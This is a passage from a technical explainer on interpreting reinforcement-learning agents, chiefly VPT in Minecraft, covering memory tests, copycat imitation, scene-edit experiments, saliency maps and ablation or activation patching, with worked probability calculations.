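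In one test, Jucys and colleagues showed VPT the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row. They took the idea from work on language models, where repeated random text had revealed heads with a special role. Head 1.2 kept attending to every fourth frame. After 508 repeats, everything the network can draw on is identical except for its age, so a rhythm that continues after that cannot come from the content of the frames. They measured attention rather than actions, so the test does not show what the rhythm contributes to play.

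The researchers based another test on the discredited belief that a single frame hidden in a film can influence viewers. They changed only frame 50 of the recording, replacing it with a later frame that showed the inventory open. Head 0.1 attended mainly to the inserted frame for most of the time it was in the window, and some other heads did so to a lesser degree.

The action probabilities also stayed slightly different, on the order of 0.1%, after the frame had left the window. This is direct evidence of a carried trace, since neither direct attention nor the game world could have produced the difference. If the 508-frame bound is right, the difference should vanish completely after frame 558, which a longer comparison could check.

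Even an effect of this size could matter in live play, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Suppose that the trace shifted the probabilities by 0.1 percentage points on each of the roughly 380 frames between leaving the window and reaching the bound. The chance that at least one sampled action would differ is then

$$1 - 0.999^{380} \approx 0.32$$

Most such differences would be trivial, such as a slightly larger mouse movement, and the real effect probably fades long before the bound. But an open inventory had little to do with the tree in front of the agent, so the test may understate how much a more relevant trace would change what the agent does.

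In the last test, to mimic someone shining a laser pointer into a robot's camera, the researchers replaced 128 frames with pure red, starting at frame 150, and then let the recording continue. The probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames. The probabilities for moving the camera, which were less certain to begin with, took much longer to recover.

Jucys and colleagues offer two explanations. The agent was looking at a tree at the time and may not have needed its memory to know what to do, or uncertain actions may be easier to disturb. The test also both removed the agent's direct view of the past and filled the window with red frames, a scene it had never encountered. The last red frame stayed within reach for more than six seconds after the normal picture returned, so the camera's slow recovery could reflect interference from the red frames, the loss of useful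 ones, or both. Resetting the memory once, when the normal frames return, would remove the past without adding red frames, and comparing the two recoveries would help separate these causes.

### The floor-memory experiment

These tests interfere with the network's record of the past. A complementary approach changes the record in the world and leaves the network alone. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to distinguish two agents that ordinarily behaved almost identically.

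The agents moved through a small T-shaped maze seen from above. A grass tile at the start of a wide corridor meant that the reward was on the left at the far end, and a sand tile meant that it was on the right. The agents could see only one tile around themselves, so the cue was out of view by the time they had to turn. One agent had a recurrent memory layer, and the other had no internal memory.

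Both agents nearly always found the reward, even though one had no memory. On seeing the cue, the agent without memory moved to the wall on the correct side and followed it to the end. Its position in the corridor preserved the information from the cue, so finding the reward does not show that an agent remembered the cue.

Déletang and colleagues tested whether each agent stored the cue internally or relied on the nearest wall. They let the agent see the cue and walk freely for three steps, then moved the agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. An agent that had stored the cue should cross back to the correct side, while one that relied on the nearest wall should continue along the wrong one.

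| Probability of reaching the reward | Agent with internal memory | Agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grass cue, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand cue, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass cue, pushed | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand cue, pushed | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent with internal memory was unaffected, while the other almost always ended up on the wrong side. The figures may understate the difference, because the researchers estimated each probability from simulated runs, starting from the assumption that every value was equally likely. With that method, 250 successes in 250 runs give 251/252, or 0.996, rather than 1, and 250 failures give 0.004 rather than 0.

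Déletang and colleagues treat reliance on the environment as a weakness because it fails when something disturbs the environment. This is fair in their maze, where the agent's position has no bearing on where the reward is. But Minecraft's inventory is a more trustworthy record. A player who loses a pickaxe should make another, and an agent that relies on remembering that it made one would do worse than an agent that checks its hotbar.

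### A matching test for VPT

Jucys and colleagues came close to such a test when they asked what prompts VPT to make a crafting table. The agent might make one after chopping wood for a while, or when it sees the top log of a tree from below. They gave the agent four logs at the start of an episode, so it had the materials without having chopped anything.

On the first try, VPT opened the inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. When the researchers tried to record this behavior on video, they had to run more than 500 episodes before it happened again. In most of the others, the agent crafted with the logs and carried on with the task. The inventory is therefore often enough for VPT to start crafting, even without a history of chopping. These results also show that a single rollout can be misleading.

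A fuller test would set the inventory and the agent's memory against each other. Researchers could let VPT play until it has just made a stone pickaxe, and then replace this with a wooden one while leaving the frames in memory intact. They could also do the reverse, keeping the stone pickaxe but swapping in a memory state saved earlier in the episode, when the agent had only a wooden one. The two explanations predict different behaviour in the middle two rows:

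| Pickaxe in the inventory | Memory state | If the inventory guides VPT | If memory guides VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Current | Looks for iron | Looks for iron |
| Wooden | Current | Makes a stone pickaxe | Looks for iron |
| Stone | Earlier | Looks for iron | Makes a stone pickaxe |
| Wooden | Earlier | Makes a stone pickaxe | Makes a stone pickaxe |

In every condition, the agent would need enough sticks and cobblestone to make another stone pickaxe, so that a lack of materials could not explain its choice. Researchers would also have to measure its response soon after the edit. After 6.4 seconds, the agent can no longer attend directly to frames from before the edit, and after 25.4 seconds it can retain no information from them. A fifth condition, in which researchers remove the stone pickaxe and immediately put it back, would show whether the edit itself disturbs the agent.

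Memory's effect is harder to isolate in Minecraft than in the maze. Pushing the maze agent to the other wall removed the only useful record of the past from its surroundings, but a Minecraft player leaves such records everywhere. If VPT looks for iron while holding a wooden pickaxe, the cause may be its memory or the fact that it is standing in a mine. The condition with the stone pickaxe and the earlier memory helps separate these explanations, because the mine is the same and only the memory differs.

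VPT samples its actions, so each condition needs many rollouts. Jucys and colleagues say one rollout takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time. A hundred rollouts for each of the four main conditions would take about 100 hours, which a university group could easily manage.

### When history only helps an agent repeat itself

Even a clear effect of the past on an agent's actions may be uninteresting. An agent trained by imitation can use earlier frames just to infer its last action and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and proposes that it arises when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can easily recover past actions from what it sees. Two consecutive frames are often enough to recover the last action.

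Training favors copying the previous action because it is nearly always right. Suppose a player holds down the attack button for three seconds to chop a tree. At 20 frames a second, a policy that repeats the previous action predicts 59 of the 60 frames correctly without using the image of the tree. At two frames a second, it would predict only five of six. It misses the first frame, where the player decides to attack, and a useful agent has to learn that decision.

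*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example from de Haan and colleagues (2019). A driving policy learns to brake when it sees the brake light come on, because the two go together in the recordings. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never gets the signal to brake. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists several studies in which policies that saw past frames performed worse than policies that saw only the current one. It adds that imitators commonly recover their past actions from the images, even when those actions are not part of the input.

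VPT's imitation stage met both conditions. Its training videos ran at 20 frames a second, and the success of the inverse dynamics model shows that frames reveal a great deal about the player's actions. Copying could also explain a problem that Baker and colleagues found. Human players pressed no key and didn't move the mouse on 35% of frames, but early versions of the imitation policy often did nothing on more than 95%.

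A small error per frame can produce a gap this large. Suppose that a player stops acting with probability 0.035 on each active frame and starts again with probability 0.065 on each idle one. The long-run share of idle frames is

$$\frac{0.035}{0.035 + 0.065} = 0.35$$

If a policy copies stopping correctly but starts again with a probability of only 0.0018, the share of idle frames rises to 95%. This happens even though the policy's probability of staying idle on an idle frame has only risen from 93.5% to 99.8%, a difference that looks minor in a test of predictions.

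Baker and colleagues do not attribute the idleness to copying, and it had at least one other source. An early design that chose each key independently of the others also produced too many idle frames. The researchers responded by removing idle frames from the training data. They later found that removing only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than removing all of them, but by then they had already trained their largest models.

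The tests on VPT do not rule out the copycat problem. An agent that used its memory only to continue its current action would also fail if its memory were reset at every step. Copying could also explain the quick recovery after the red frames, because the resumed recording showed the agent's arm swinging at the tree, and two or three such frames would be enough for a copycat policy to start attacking again.

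VPT must do more than repeat its last action, since it walks up to trees and begins to attack them, and its reinforcement learning stage rewarded progress that repetition alone could not achieve. But it could still rely on its last action more than on older events. Researchers could measure this by pairing one current frame with different histories. If changing only the four frames before it shifts the action probabilities, while changing the 123 older frames in the window hardly does, the direct influence of memory is mostly to keep VPT doing what it was just doing. A shift from changing the older frames would be better evidence that VPT keeps track of its stage in the task.

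Many remedies for copying restrict what the policy can learn from the past. *Fighting Copycat Agents* trains the policy against an adversary so that the policy ignores its previous action. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the network instead, and reduces copying in simulated driving and robot control. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a study of driving, describes an earlier method that hides the vehicle's past positions in half of the training examples, which forces the network to use other cues.

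Yue and colleagues instead gave an agent its own past actions as input. The agent plays many 3D games from the screen at 20 frames a second, and with this input it held an action over several frames before switching, as people do. Leaving out past actions prevents this form of copying but made the agent's play less humanlike. Continuing the last action is thus part of competent play, and is a fault only when it stops the agent from responding to a reason to change.

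Copying was strong when Yue and colleagues had little training data and the main network predicted every key and mouse movement directly. It became much weaker when they added data and a small second network to work out the individual keys and movements. They then trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to 8,300 hours of human play. By an approximate measure, larger models and longer training made the policy depend more on the causes of the player's actions. In a smaller experiment with a stricter measure, more data and deeper networks also increased this dependence.

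VPT has 248 million parameters, near the lower end of that range, but it learned from about eight times as many hours of video. Its labels were also noisier, because a model inferred them, and its data came from a single game. These differences make it hard to predict from Yue and colleagues' results how much VPT copies, so finding out would require running the test with paired histories on VPT itself.

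## Feature reliance: editing the scene to find what the agent responds to

When VPT walks up to a tree and attacks it, the screen shows a brown trunk, green leaves, the agent's own arm and, early in an episode, an empty hotbar. Any of these could prompt the attack. Feature reliance means that an agent's actions depend on a particular visible property. Researchers show it by changing only that property and checking whether the actions change. The floor-memory experiment applied the same logic to what an agent remembers.

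### Observation and intervention

Leaves nearly always appear with a trunk, so watching more rollouts would not show whether leaves prompt VPT to attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that VPT attacks in 60% of the frames with leaves in the centre of the view and in 10% of the rest. An agent that responded only to trunks would produce much the same figures as one that responded to leaves.

The researcher has to put leaves into a scene or take them out. Causal analysis uses a different notation for each case:

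$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{leaves}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{attack} \mid do(\text{leaves}))$$

P(attack | leaves) is the probability that the agent attacks when leaves happen to be in view, and P(attack | do(leaves)) is the probability when someone has placed leaves there, whatever else the scene contains. A causal model calculates each variable from its causes plus some randomness. The do-operator replaces the calculation for one variable with a fixed value and keeps the other calculations unchanged, so the presence of leaves no longer indicates whether there is a trunk. The agent relies on leaves if its probability of attacking differs between do(leaves) and do(no leaves).

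### The grass-sand experiment

Déletang and colleagues built a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end. In the ordinary version, the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. They trained agent A only on these two combinations, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. They then used 1,000 rollouts to estimate how often each agent chose each end.

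| Condition | Choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maze, pill on the left | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Ordinary maze, pill on the right | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| do(pill on the left) | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| do(pill on the right) | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| do(sand floor) | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| do(grass floor) | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The published table pairs grass with left and sand with right, the reverse of the written description. The rows here follow the description.)

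Both agents nearly always found the pill in ordinary mazes. When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, agent A found it only about half the time, while agent B was unaffected.

The calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let $R$ be the pill's position, $F$ the floor and $T$ the end the agent chooses. In ordinary mazes,

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid R{=}\text{left}) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\, P(F{=}f \mid R{=}\text{left})$$

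When the pill is on the left, the floor is always sand, so sand has a weight of 1 and grass a weight of 0. The sum reduces to how often the agent goes left on sand, which is 0.996 for agent A.

When the researchers place the pill themselves, its position says nothing about the floor. Each floor then counts according to its overall frequency:

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid do(R{=}\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\, P(F{=}f)$$

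The two floors are about equally common. The grass term describes a combination that never occurs in ordinary mazes, a grass floor with the pill on the left. If agent A goes by the floor alone, it turns left there with a probability of about 1 − 0.987 = 0.013. The result is

$$0.5 \times 0.996 + 0.5 \times 0.013 \approx 0.505$$

This is close to the reported 0.536, and a sample with slightly more sand floors than grass floors would explain the gap. For agent B, both terms are close to 1, so the weights make little difference.

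Agent A earned the same reward in training whether it followed the pill or the floor, so training didn't favor either one. Moving the pill showed that agent A wasn't following it, but showing that it was following the floor took a second intervention. Déletang and colleagues point out that this second step can be much harder, because the analyst has to think of the right feature to test.

### A procedure for scene edits

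The same approach works for an agent that sees a game screen, although there are many more features to consider:

1. List the rival features that could explain the action, and work out what each predicts for an edited scene.
2. Change one feature at a time, keeping the agent's position, view, inventory and memory the same.
3. Randomise anything that cannot stay the same, such as the landscape or the side of the screen on which an object appears.
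4. Make a control edit of similar size to something that should not matter.
5. Compare the agent's action probabilities, or what it ends up doing, between the versions.

Testing whether trunks or leaves draw VPT towards a tree requires four scenes: one with both, one with only the trunk, one with only the leaves and one with neither. A researcher who only removed each feature in turn from a complete tree might wrongly conclude that neither matters, because the agent would still approach if either feature alone were enough to attract it.

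Comparing action probabilities takes little computation because the network produces them for every frame, without sampling. Outcomes show what the agent does, but they vary between rollouts. Jucys and colleagues mainly compared probabilities, since detecting a change in behaviour could take hundreds or thousands of rollouts per experiment. They also compared the logarithms of the probabilities, which makes changes in rare actions easier to see. A rise from 0.01% to 1% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both about one percentage point, but the first raises the natural logarithm by 4.6 and the second by 0.02.

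### What spoils an edit

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls this a fat-hand intervention and gives the example of moving the agent to a new position in order to study something else. Removing a tree's leaves has a similar problem because it also exposes the sky and brightens the picture. A control edit that brightens the same area without removing the leaves would help separate the two effects.

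An edit can also produce an image that the game would never draw, such as a tree with a grey square over its leaves. The network never saw such images in training, so its response may be a poor guide to how it behaves in normal play. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the frame, which keeps the image consistent with the game's rules but doesn't guarantee a familiar scene. Some edits look odd but produce scenes that do occur in the game. In Minecraft, for instance, leaves without a trunk are common after a player has chopped a tree.

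If an edit makes the game harder, an agent's score may drop even if the agent doesn't rely on the edited feature. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore concentrated on edits that should make Atari games easier, or at least no harder. They tested this on about 130 people, who each practised one of 15 games and then played an edited version. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why an agent does worse in those versions.

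Even then, the drop in score may not reveal which feature the agent relied on. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Stopping all the cars cut the score of an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, from 31 to about 8. The agent evidently depended on the moving traffic in some way, but the edit stopped every car at once.

### Two trials with VPT

Jucys and colleagues tried simple scene edits on VPT. In one, VPT began an episode holding an iron pickaxe, with a tree and diamond ore within reach. During training, a diamond earned about 20 times as much reward as a log, but VPT normally starts an episode by chopping a tree. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

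We can infer very little about VPT's preference from one choice of each. The 95% confidence interval for its probability of choosing the ore runs from about 1% to 99%. More runs would narrow that interval but would not explain the choice. VPT usually finds diamond ore deep underground, minutes into an episode and after making the pickaxe itself, so several familiar cues were missing.

Further edits could show what determines the agent's choice. A researcher could replace the iron pickaxe with a stone one, which cannot mine diamonds. If the agent went for the ore just as often, its choice would not depend on which pickaxe it had. Replacing the ore with ordinary stone would show whether the diamonds attract the agent, and swapping the two objects' positions would reveal any preference for one side.

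The other trial was the one with spare logs, which VPT dropped on the first try and then not again for more than 500 episodes. If the behaviour occurs about once in 500 episodes, the chance of seeing it on the first try was only 0.2%. Had the researchers stopped there, they might have concluded that VPT cannot use logs it hasn't chopped. The opposite mistake is just as easy. A researcher who ran 100 episodes would have an 82% chance of never seeing the behaviour at all:

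$$0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$$

Jucys and colleagues themselves describe these trials as anecdotes, like stories of surprising animal behaviour, and not as proof of a mechanism.

### Saliency maps

With so many features on the screen, researchers need some way to decide which to test. Saliency maps can suggest candidates. They highlight the parts of an image to which the network's output is most sensitive. A gradient saliency map assigns each pixel value $x_p$ the number

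$$S_p = \left| \frac{\partial f_a(x)}{\partial x_p} \right|$$

where $f_a(x)$ is the network's score for action $a$ on frame $x$. A large $S_p$ means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score relatively quickly. These maps tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds small random changes to many copies of the frame and averages the resulting gradients.

Unlike VPT's attention weights, a saliency map can distinguish between objects in the same frame. But it measures the effect of a tiny change, and removing an object is a large one. Suppose the score for approaching a tree rises with the number of green pixels until there are 100, then levels off. If a tree has 300 green pixels, changing any one of them has no effect, so the leaves are blank on the map. Yet removing all the leaves would eliminate their contribution to the score.

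Jucys and colleagues produced both kinds of map for VPT. When the agent was chopping logs, the maps highlighted the tree. When the agent was farther away, they highlighted the foliage more than the trunk. This suggests that VPT finds trees by their leaves. The four scenes described earlier could test this.

When VPT's inventory was empty, the maps of the inventory screen highlighted the first hotbar slot, the off-hand slot and the crafting area. VPT copes well when the researchers put its items in different slots, so the highlighted slot does not mean that VPT needs its items there. One possible test is to place the same logs in one slot at a time and compare the probabilities of the cursor movements that follow.

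The maps passed two sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it reflects the image and not what the network has learned. The second compares the map with one from a network trained on scrambled labels, and the two should differ. Passing both checks makes it unlikely that VPT's maps merely trace edges in the image, but it does not establish that VPT uses foliage to find trees.

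### Testing what the maps suggest

Many researchers have drawn such conclusions without testing them. In a survey of 90 papers on reinforcement learning, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations themselves. One concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. They reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant or made it count down. The agent played worse when the displayed numbers jumped around, usually because it died early, so it did rely on the display to some extent. But the display's saliency changed over time in almost the same way in every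 version, so the map could not show which edits would make the agent play worse.

In the same game, the researchers found no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect on it. Enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached because people watching the saliency maps noticed the striking moments.

The remaining test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. According to a well-known account, Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but the highlighting weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. The highlighting therefore depended on something about the location as well as on the tunnel. This makes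 the map weaker evidence for the account, but it does not show that the account is false, because the test measured saliency and not the agent's shots.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring possible explanations but cannot confirm them. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) give a later, more favourable example of this use in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency of each object over a set of Breakout frames for ten agents trained with each of four algorithms. The bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

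The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, which has no effect on how the game works. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the other two kinds of agent played as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, did not affect any of the agents. The saliency figures had correctly indicated which agents were vulnerable.

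This result may not apply to every DQN agent, however. When Blüml and colleagues made all the bricks red, their DQN agents scored about as well as before (144 points, compared with 123 before the change). The two groups studied separately trained agents and may have used different colour changes, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

Beylier and colleagues also used an edit to rule out a feature. They built a version of Pong with two balls and gave trained agents 100 trials in which an agent could play only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency. When the researchers swapped the balls' colours, the agents kept their preferences, so colour alone could not explain the choice.

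### The opponent's paddle in Pong

According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most experiments with saliency maps have used Atari games. Ordinary Pong, one of the simplest of these games, contains a cue that the maps did not reveal. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's height is almost as informative as the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights.

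They noticed the problem in an agent designed to be easy to inspect. It receives a list of objects and the distances between them, and chooses its actions with a decision tree that a person can read. In the example they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Saliency-style maps of conventional agents did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer might expect for a sensible strategy.

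Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Conventional agents that had easily beaten the opponent fell to the level of random play, but the unfamiliar sight of a screen with only one paddle could have contributed to the drop. In a second version, the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after it returned the ball. Every object looked normal, and only the link between the opponent's position and the ball was broken.

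Blüml and colleagues later ran this second version on more agents. They edited the game's memory to hold the opponent's vertical position constant whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. A Pong score is the difference in points between the players and runs from −21 to 21.

| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stays still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
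| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily, even though a motionless opponent should be easier to beat. Pong was among the games in which people improved. The IMPALA agents were the exception, and their small drop is within the range of uncertainty. They used both a different algorithm and a more complex network than the others, so the comparison does not show which protected them. Their result still shows that an agent can learn Pong without depending heavily on the opponent's paddle, despite the near-perfect correlation.

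Delfosse and colleagues confirmed that the opponent's paddle is unnecessary by removing it from the inputs of their inspectable agent and retraining the agent. The retrained agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

### Automating the tests

Thinking of rival features and building a scene for each takes time. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work for agents that play Crafter. A language model drafts an explanation of an agent's decision and splits it into separate claims. To test a claim, it edits the game state, runs the agent on the edited version and compares the agent's action with the one the claim predicts. For example, if the draft explanation is that the agent crafts a stone pickaxe because it is looking for iron, the model can remove the iron and check whether the agent still crafts the pickaxe.

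The system labels each claim it tests as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. A claim is inconclusive if the edit is invalid or the result is ambiguous. The final explanation omits or rewrites refuted claims, and omits inconclusive ones or presents them as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they predicted the agent's actions in further edited states. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 17% when the system skipped the tests. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without running any tests gave 18%, so almost all the improvement came from the tests. The predictions differed between explanations, and some explanations may have led to easier predictions.

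More than half of the predictions still failed. The system also rejects a claim if removing the feature doesn't change the action, which could be wrong when another feature is enough to produce the same action. For example, an agent that would approach either a trunk or leaves would appear to rely on neither if they were removed one at a time.

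## Ablation and steering: changing the network's activity

Editing a scene can show that VPT's actions depend on leaves or trunks, but not which parts of the network produce that dependence. To find out, researchers change the network's internal activity while it runs. In ablation, they replace part of the activity with zero or an average value and see which behaviours fail. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activity to push behaviour in a given direction.

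### Zeros, averages and activity from another run

Zero ablation sets some or all of the numbers in a head's output to zero. The later layers adapted during training to the values the head normally produces, so zero is not a neutral input for them. If a number usually lies between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 gives those layers an input they have never received. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, calls zero ablation out-of-distribution by construction.

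Ablation can do such general damage that it reveals little. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) zeroed single layers in several robot-control models. One of them, X-VLA, normally completed 88% to 99% of its tasks but completed none whichever layer they zeroed, so the test could not show what any particular layer does. Zeroing layers in another model, SmolVLA, had little effect on some tasks, where average success fell only from 74.8% to 71.0%.

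Mean ablation replaces each number with its average over many frames, which would be about 10 in the example above. The later layers then receive a typical value that carries no information about the current frame. If behaviour changes, the number's variation from frame to frame probably mattered. However, an average can also be unlike the values the network normally produces. For example, Head 2.2 alternates between two modes, and the average of its outputs may resemble neither.

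Activation patching replaces activity in one run of the network with activity from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends it over ablation because the researcher can choose how the two inputs differ. For example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying in activity from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that handle the landmark, but not those that handle English grammar or locations in general. For VPT, the two inputs could be a scene with a tree and the same scene without it.

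The direction of the copying determines what the result means:

- Researchers can copy a head's output from the run without the tree into the run with it. If the probability of attacking falls, the head's response to the tree was necessary for the attack in that scene.
- They can also copy the output from the run with the tree into the run without it. If the probability rises, that output was sufficient to prompt an attack, given everything else in the scene.

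A component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two heads respond to trees and either is enough to trigger an attack. When a tree is present, copying the treeless output into one head changes nothing because the other still responds. But copying the tree output into either head triggers an attack even when there is no tree. If an attack requires both heads, the results are reversed. The network may therefore still use a head even if zeroing it has no effect.

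Patching results also depend on the choice of second input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) located the layers involved in recalling facts by adding random noise to the subject of a sentence and, separately, by swapping the subject for a similar one. The noise made the most important layers look two to five times as influential as the swap did. Zhang and Nanda suspect the noise disrupts the network's normal workings. A patching experiment on VPT would therefore do better to replace the tree with an open field than to cover it with random noise.

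### The attack head that VPT can do without

In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of VPT involved in mining diamonds and the steps leading up to it. They mean-ablated each attention head in turn. Ablating head 0.9 significantly changed the gap between the logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) for attacking and not attacking, but the agent still completed its tasks about as well as before.

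The head therefore influences the attack score, but the agent doesn't need it to play. Compensation by other heads can't explain why performance stayed intact. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which take over when researchers disable the head that normally does a job. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which can make a head look less important than it is. But any backup in VPT would have acted before the network produced its logits, so the change measured in the logits is what remained after compensation.

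A more likely reason is that VPT is often nearly certain about attacking. If the ablation lowers the attack score by 1, the probability may fall only from 99.99% to 99.97%. The chance of attacking without a break for the 60 frames it takes to chop a log then falls from 99.4% to 98.4%:

$$0.9999^{60} \approx 0.994, \qquad 0.99973^{60} \approx 0.984$$

If the agent does stop, it can simply start again.

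Task completion is also a coarse measure, and a small test could easily miss a modest loss of skill. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 75% in VPT's success at making an iron pickaxe would take roughly 1,100 rollouts of each version of the network, or about 275 hours of processor time per version.

Head 0.9 may not be specific to attacking, either. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single heads often serve several functions, so heads are not necessarily a network's natural working parts. Head 0.9 nearly always attends to the previous frame, which shows whether the agent's arm was swinging. It could therefore help the agent continue whatever it was just doing, and affect the attack score because attacks last many frames. To test this, researchers could record the head's output just after a frame of attacking and copy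 it into a matching scene where the agent had been standing still.

### Ablating 8,192 outputs one at a time

Jucys and colleagues looked for a finer way to influence the agent. They recorded a 15-second episode of 300 frames in which VPT runs up to a villager standing under leaves, punches it for a few seconds, and then looks up to chop the logs above. On each frame, they set one number in one head's output to zero, noted the new action probabilities, and restored the number. They did this for all 128 outputs of each of the 16 heads in each of the four layers, which makes 8,192 ablations per frame and nearly 2.5 million altered predictions in total.

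They used zero ablation for simplicity, after seeing no large differences between it and mean ablation. This similarity makes it less likely that the results come from zeros being unusual values for the network. In the one frame they show in detail, the layer 0 outputs with the largest effect came from head 0.9, which agrees with Joseph and colleagues' result.

For each frame, they then took the largest change in attack probability that any ablation produced. This change was substantial only when the attack probability was intermediate. When it was near 0% or 100%, none of the 8,192 ablations made a noticeable difference.

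For this episode, it is sound to conclude that zeroing one number in one head will not stop an agent that is almost sure to attack. But a decision that depends on many outputs together could stay the same when any one of them is zeroed. Jucys and colleagues acknowledge that they ablated only single outputs, and suggest ablating the connections between heads instead.

It is less clear whether the outputs really have less influence inside the network when the agent is certain. Converting scores into probabilities compresses differences near 0% and 100%, so an ablation could change the score by the same amount everywhere and still appear to matter only at intermediate probabilities. To check this, Jucys and colleagues repeated the comparison with log probabilities. They found almost the same pattern and concluded that compression was not the explanation.

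### Why log-probabilities cannot settle the question

The mathematics does not support that conclusion for frames where the agent is nearly certain to attack. The following calculation does not appear in Jucys and colleagues' paper. Let $p$ be the probability of attacking and $z$ its log-odds:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The log-odds measure how strongly the network's scores favour attacking over not attacking, and they have no upper or lower limit. A small change in $z$ affects the probability and its logarithm at these rates:

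$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d(\ln p)}{dz} = 1-p$$

Both rates approach zero as $p$ approaches 1, so switching to log-probabilities does not remove the compression there. It does remove it near $p = 0$, where the second rate is close to 1. Lowering the log-odds by one unit from different starting points shows the difference:

| Attack probability before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
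|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00004 | −0.00006 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9997 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |

The ablation is equally strong in every row, but a plot of probabilities would show a large change only in the second. A plot of log-probabilities would also show a large change in the first row, but the ablation would still appear to have no effect in the last.

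This matches what Jucys and colleagues observed. The only difference they report between their two plots is that log-probabilities show some effect near the start of the episode, when the probability of attacking is close to 0%. So some outputs influence the attack score even when the agent is almost certain not to attack. The apparent lack of influence when it is almost certain to attack could be due to compression alone.

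Comparing changes in log-odds would distinguish between two explanations. If the changes are about as large on frames where the network is confident as on frames where it is uncertain, the pattern comes from the conversion to probabilities. If they are much smaller on the confident frames, the network's preference for attacking is harder to change there, perhaps because several heads support it. At a probability of 99.99% the log-odds are 9.2, so an ablation would have to lower them by that much to bring the probability of attacking down to 50%.

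The calculation is easy to run. VPT assigns a score $s_b$ to each of its 8,641 button combinations, some of which include attacking, so

$$z = \ln\!\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{attack}} e^{s_b} \;-\; \ln\!\sum_{b\,\notin\,\text{attack}} e^{s_b}$$

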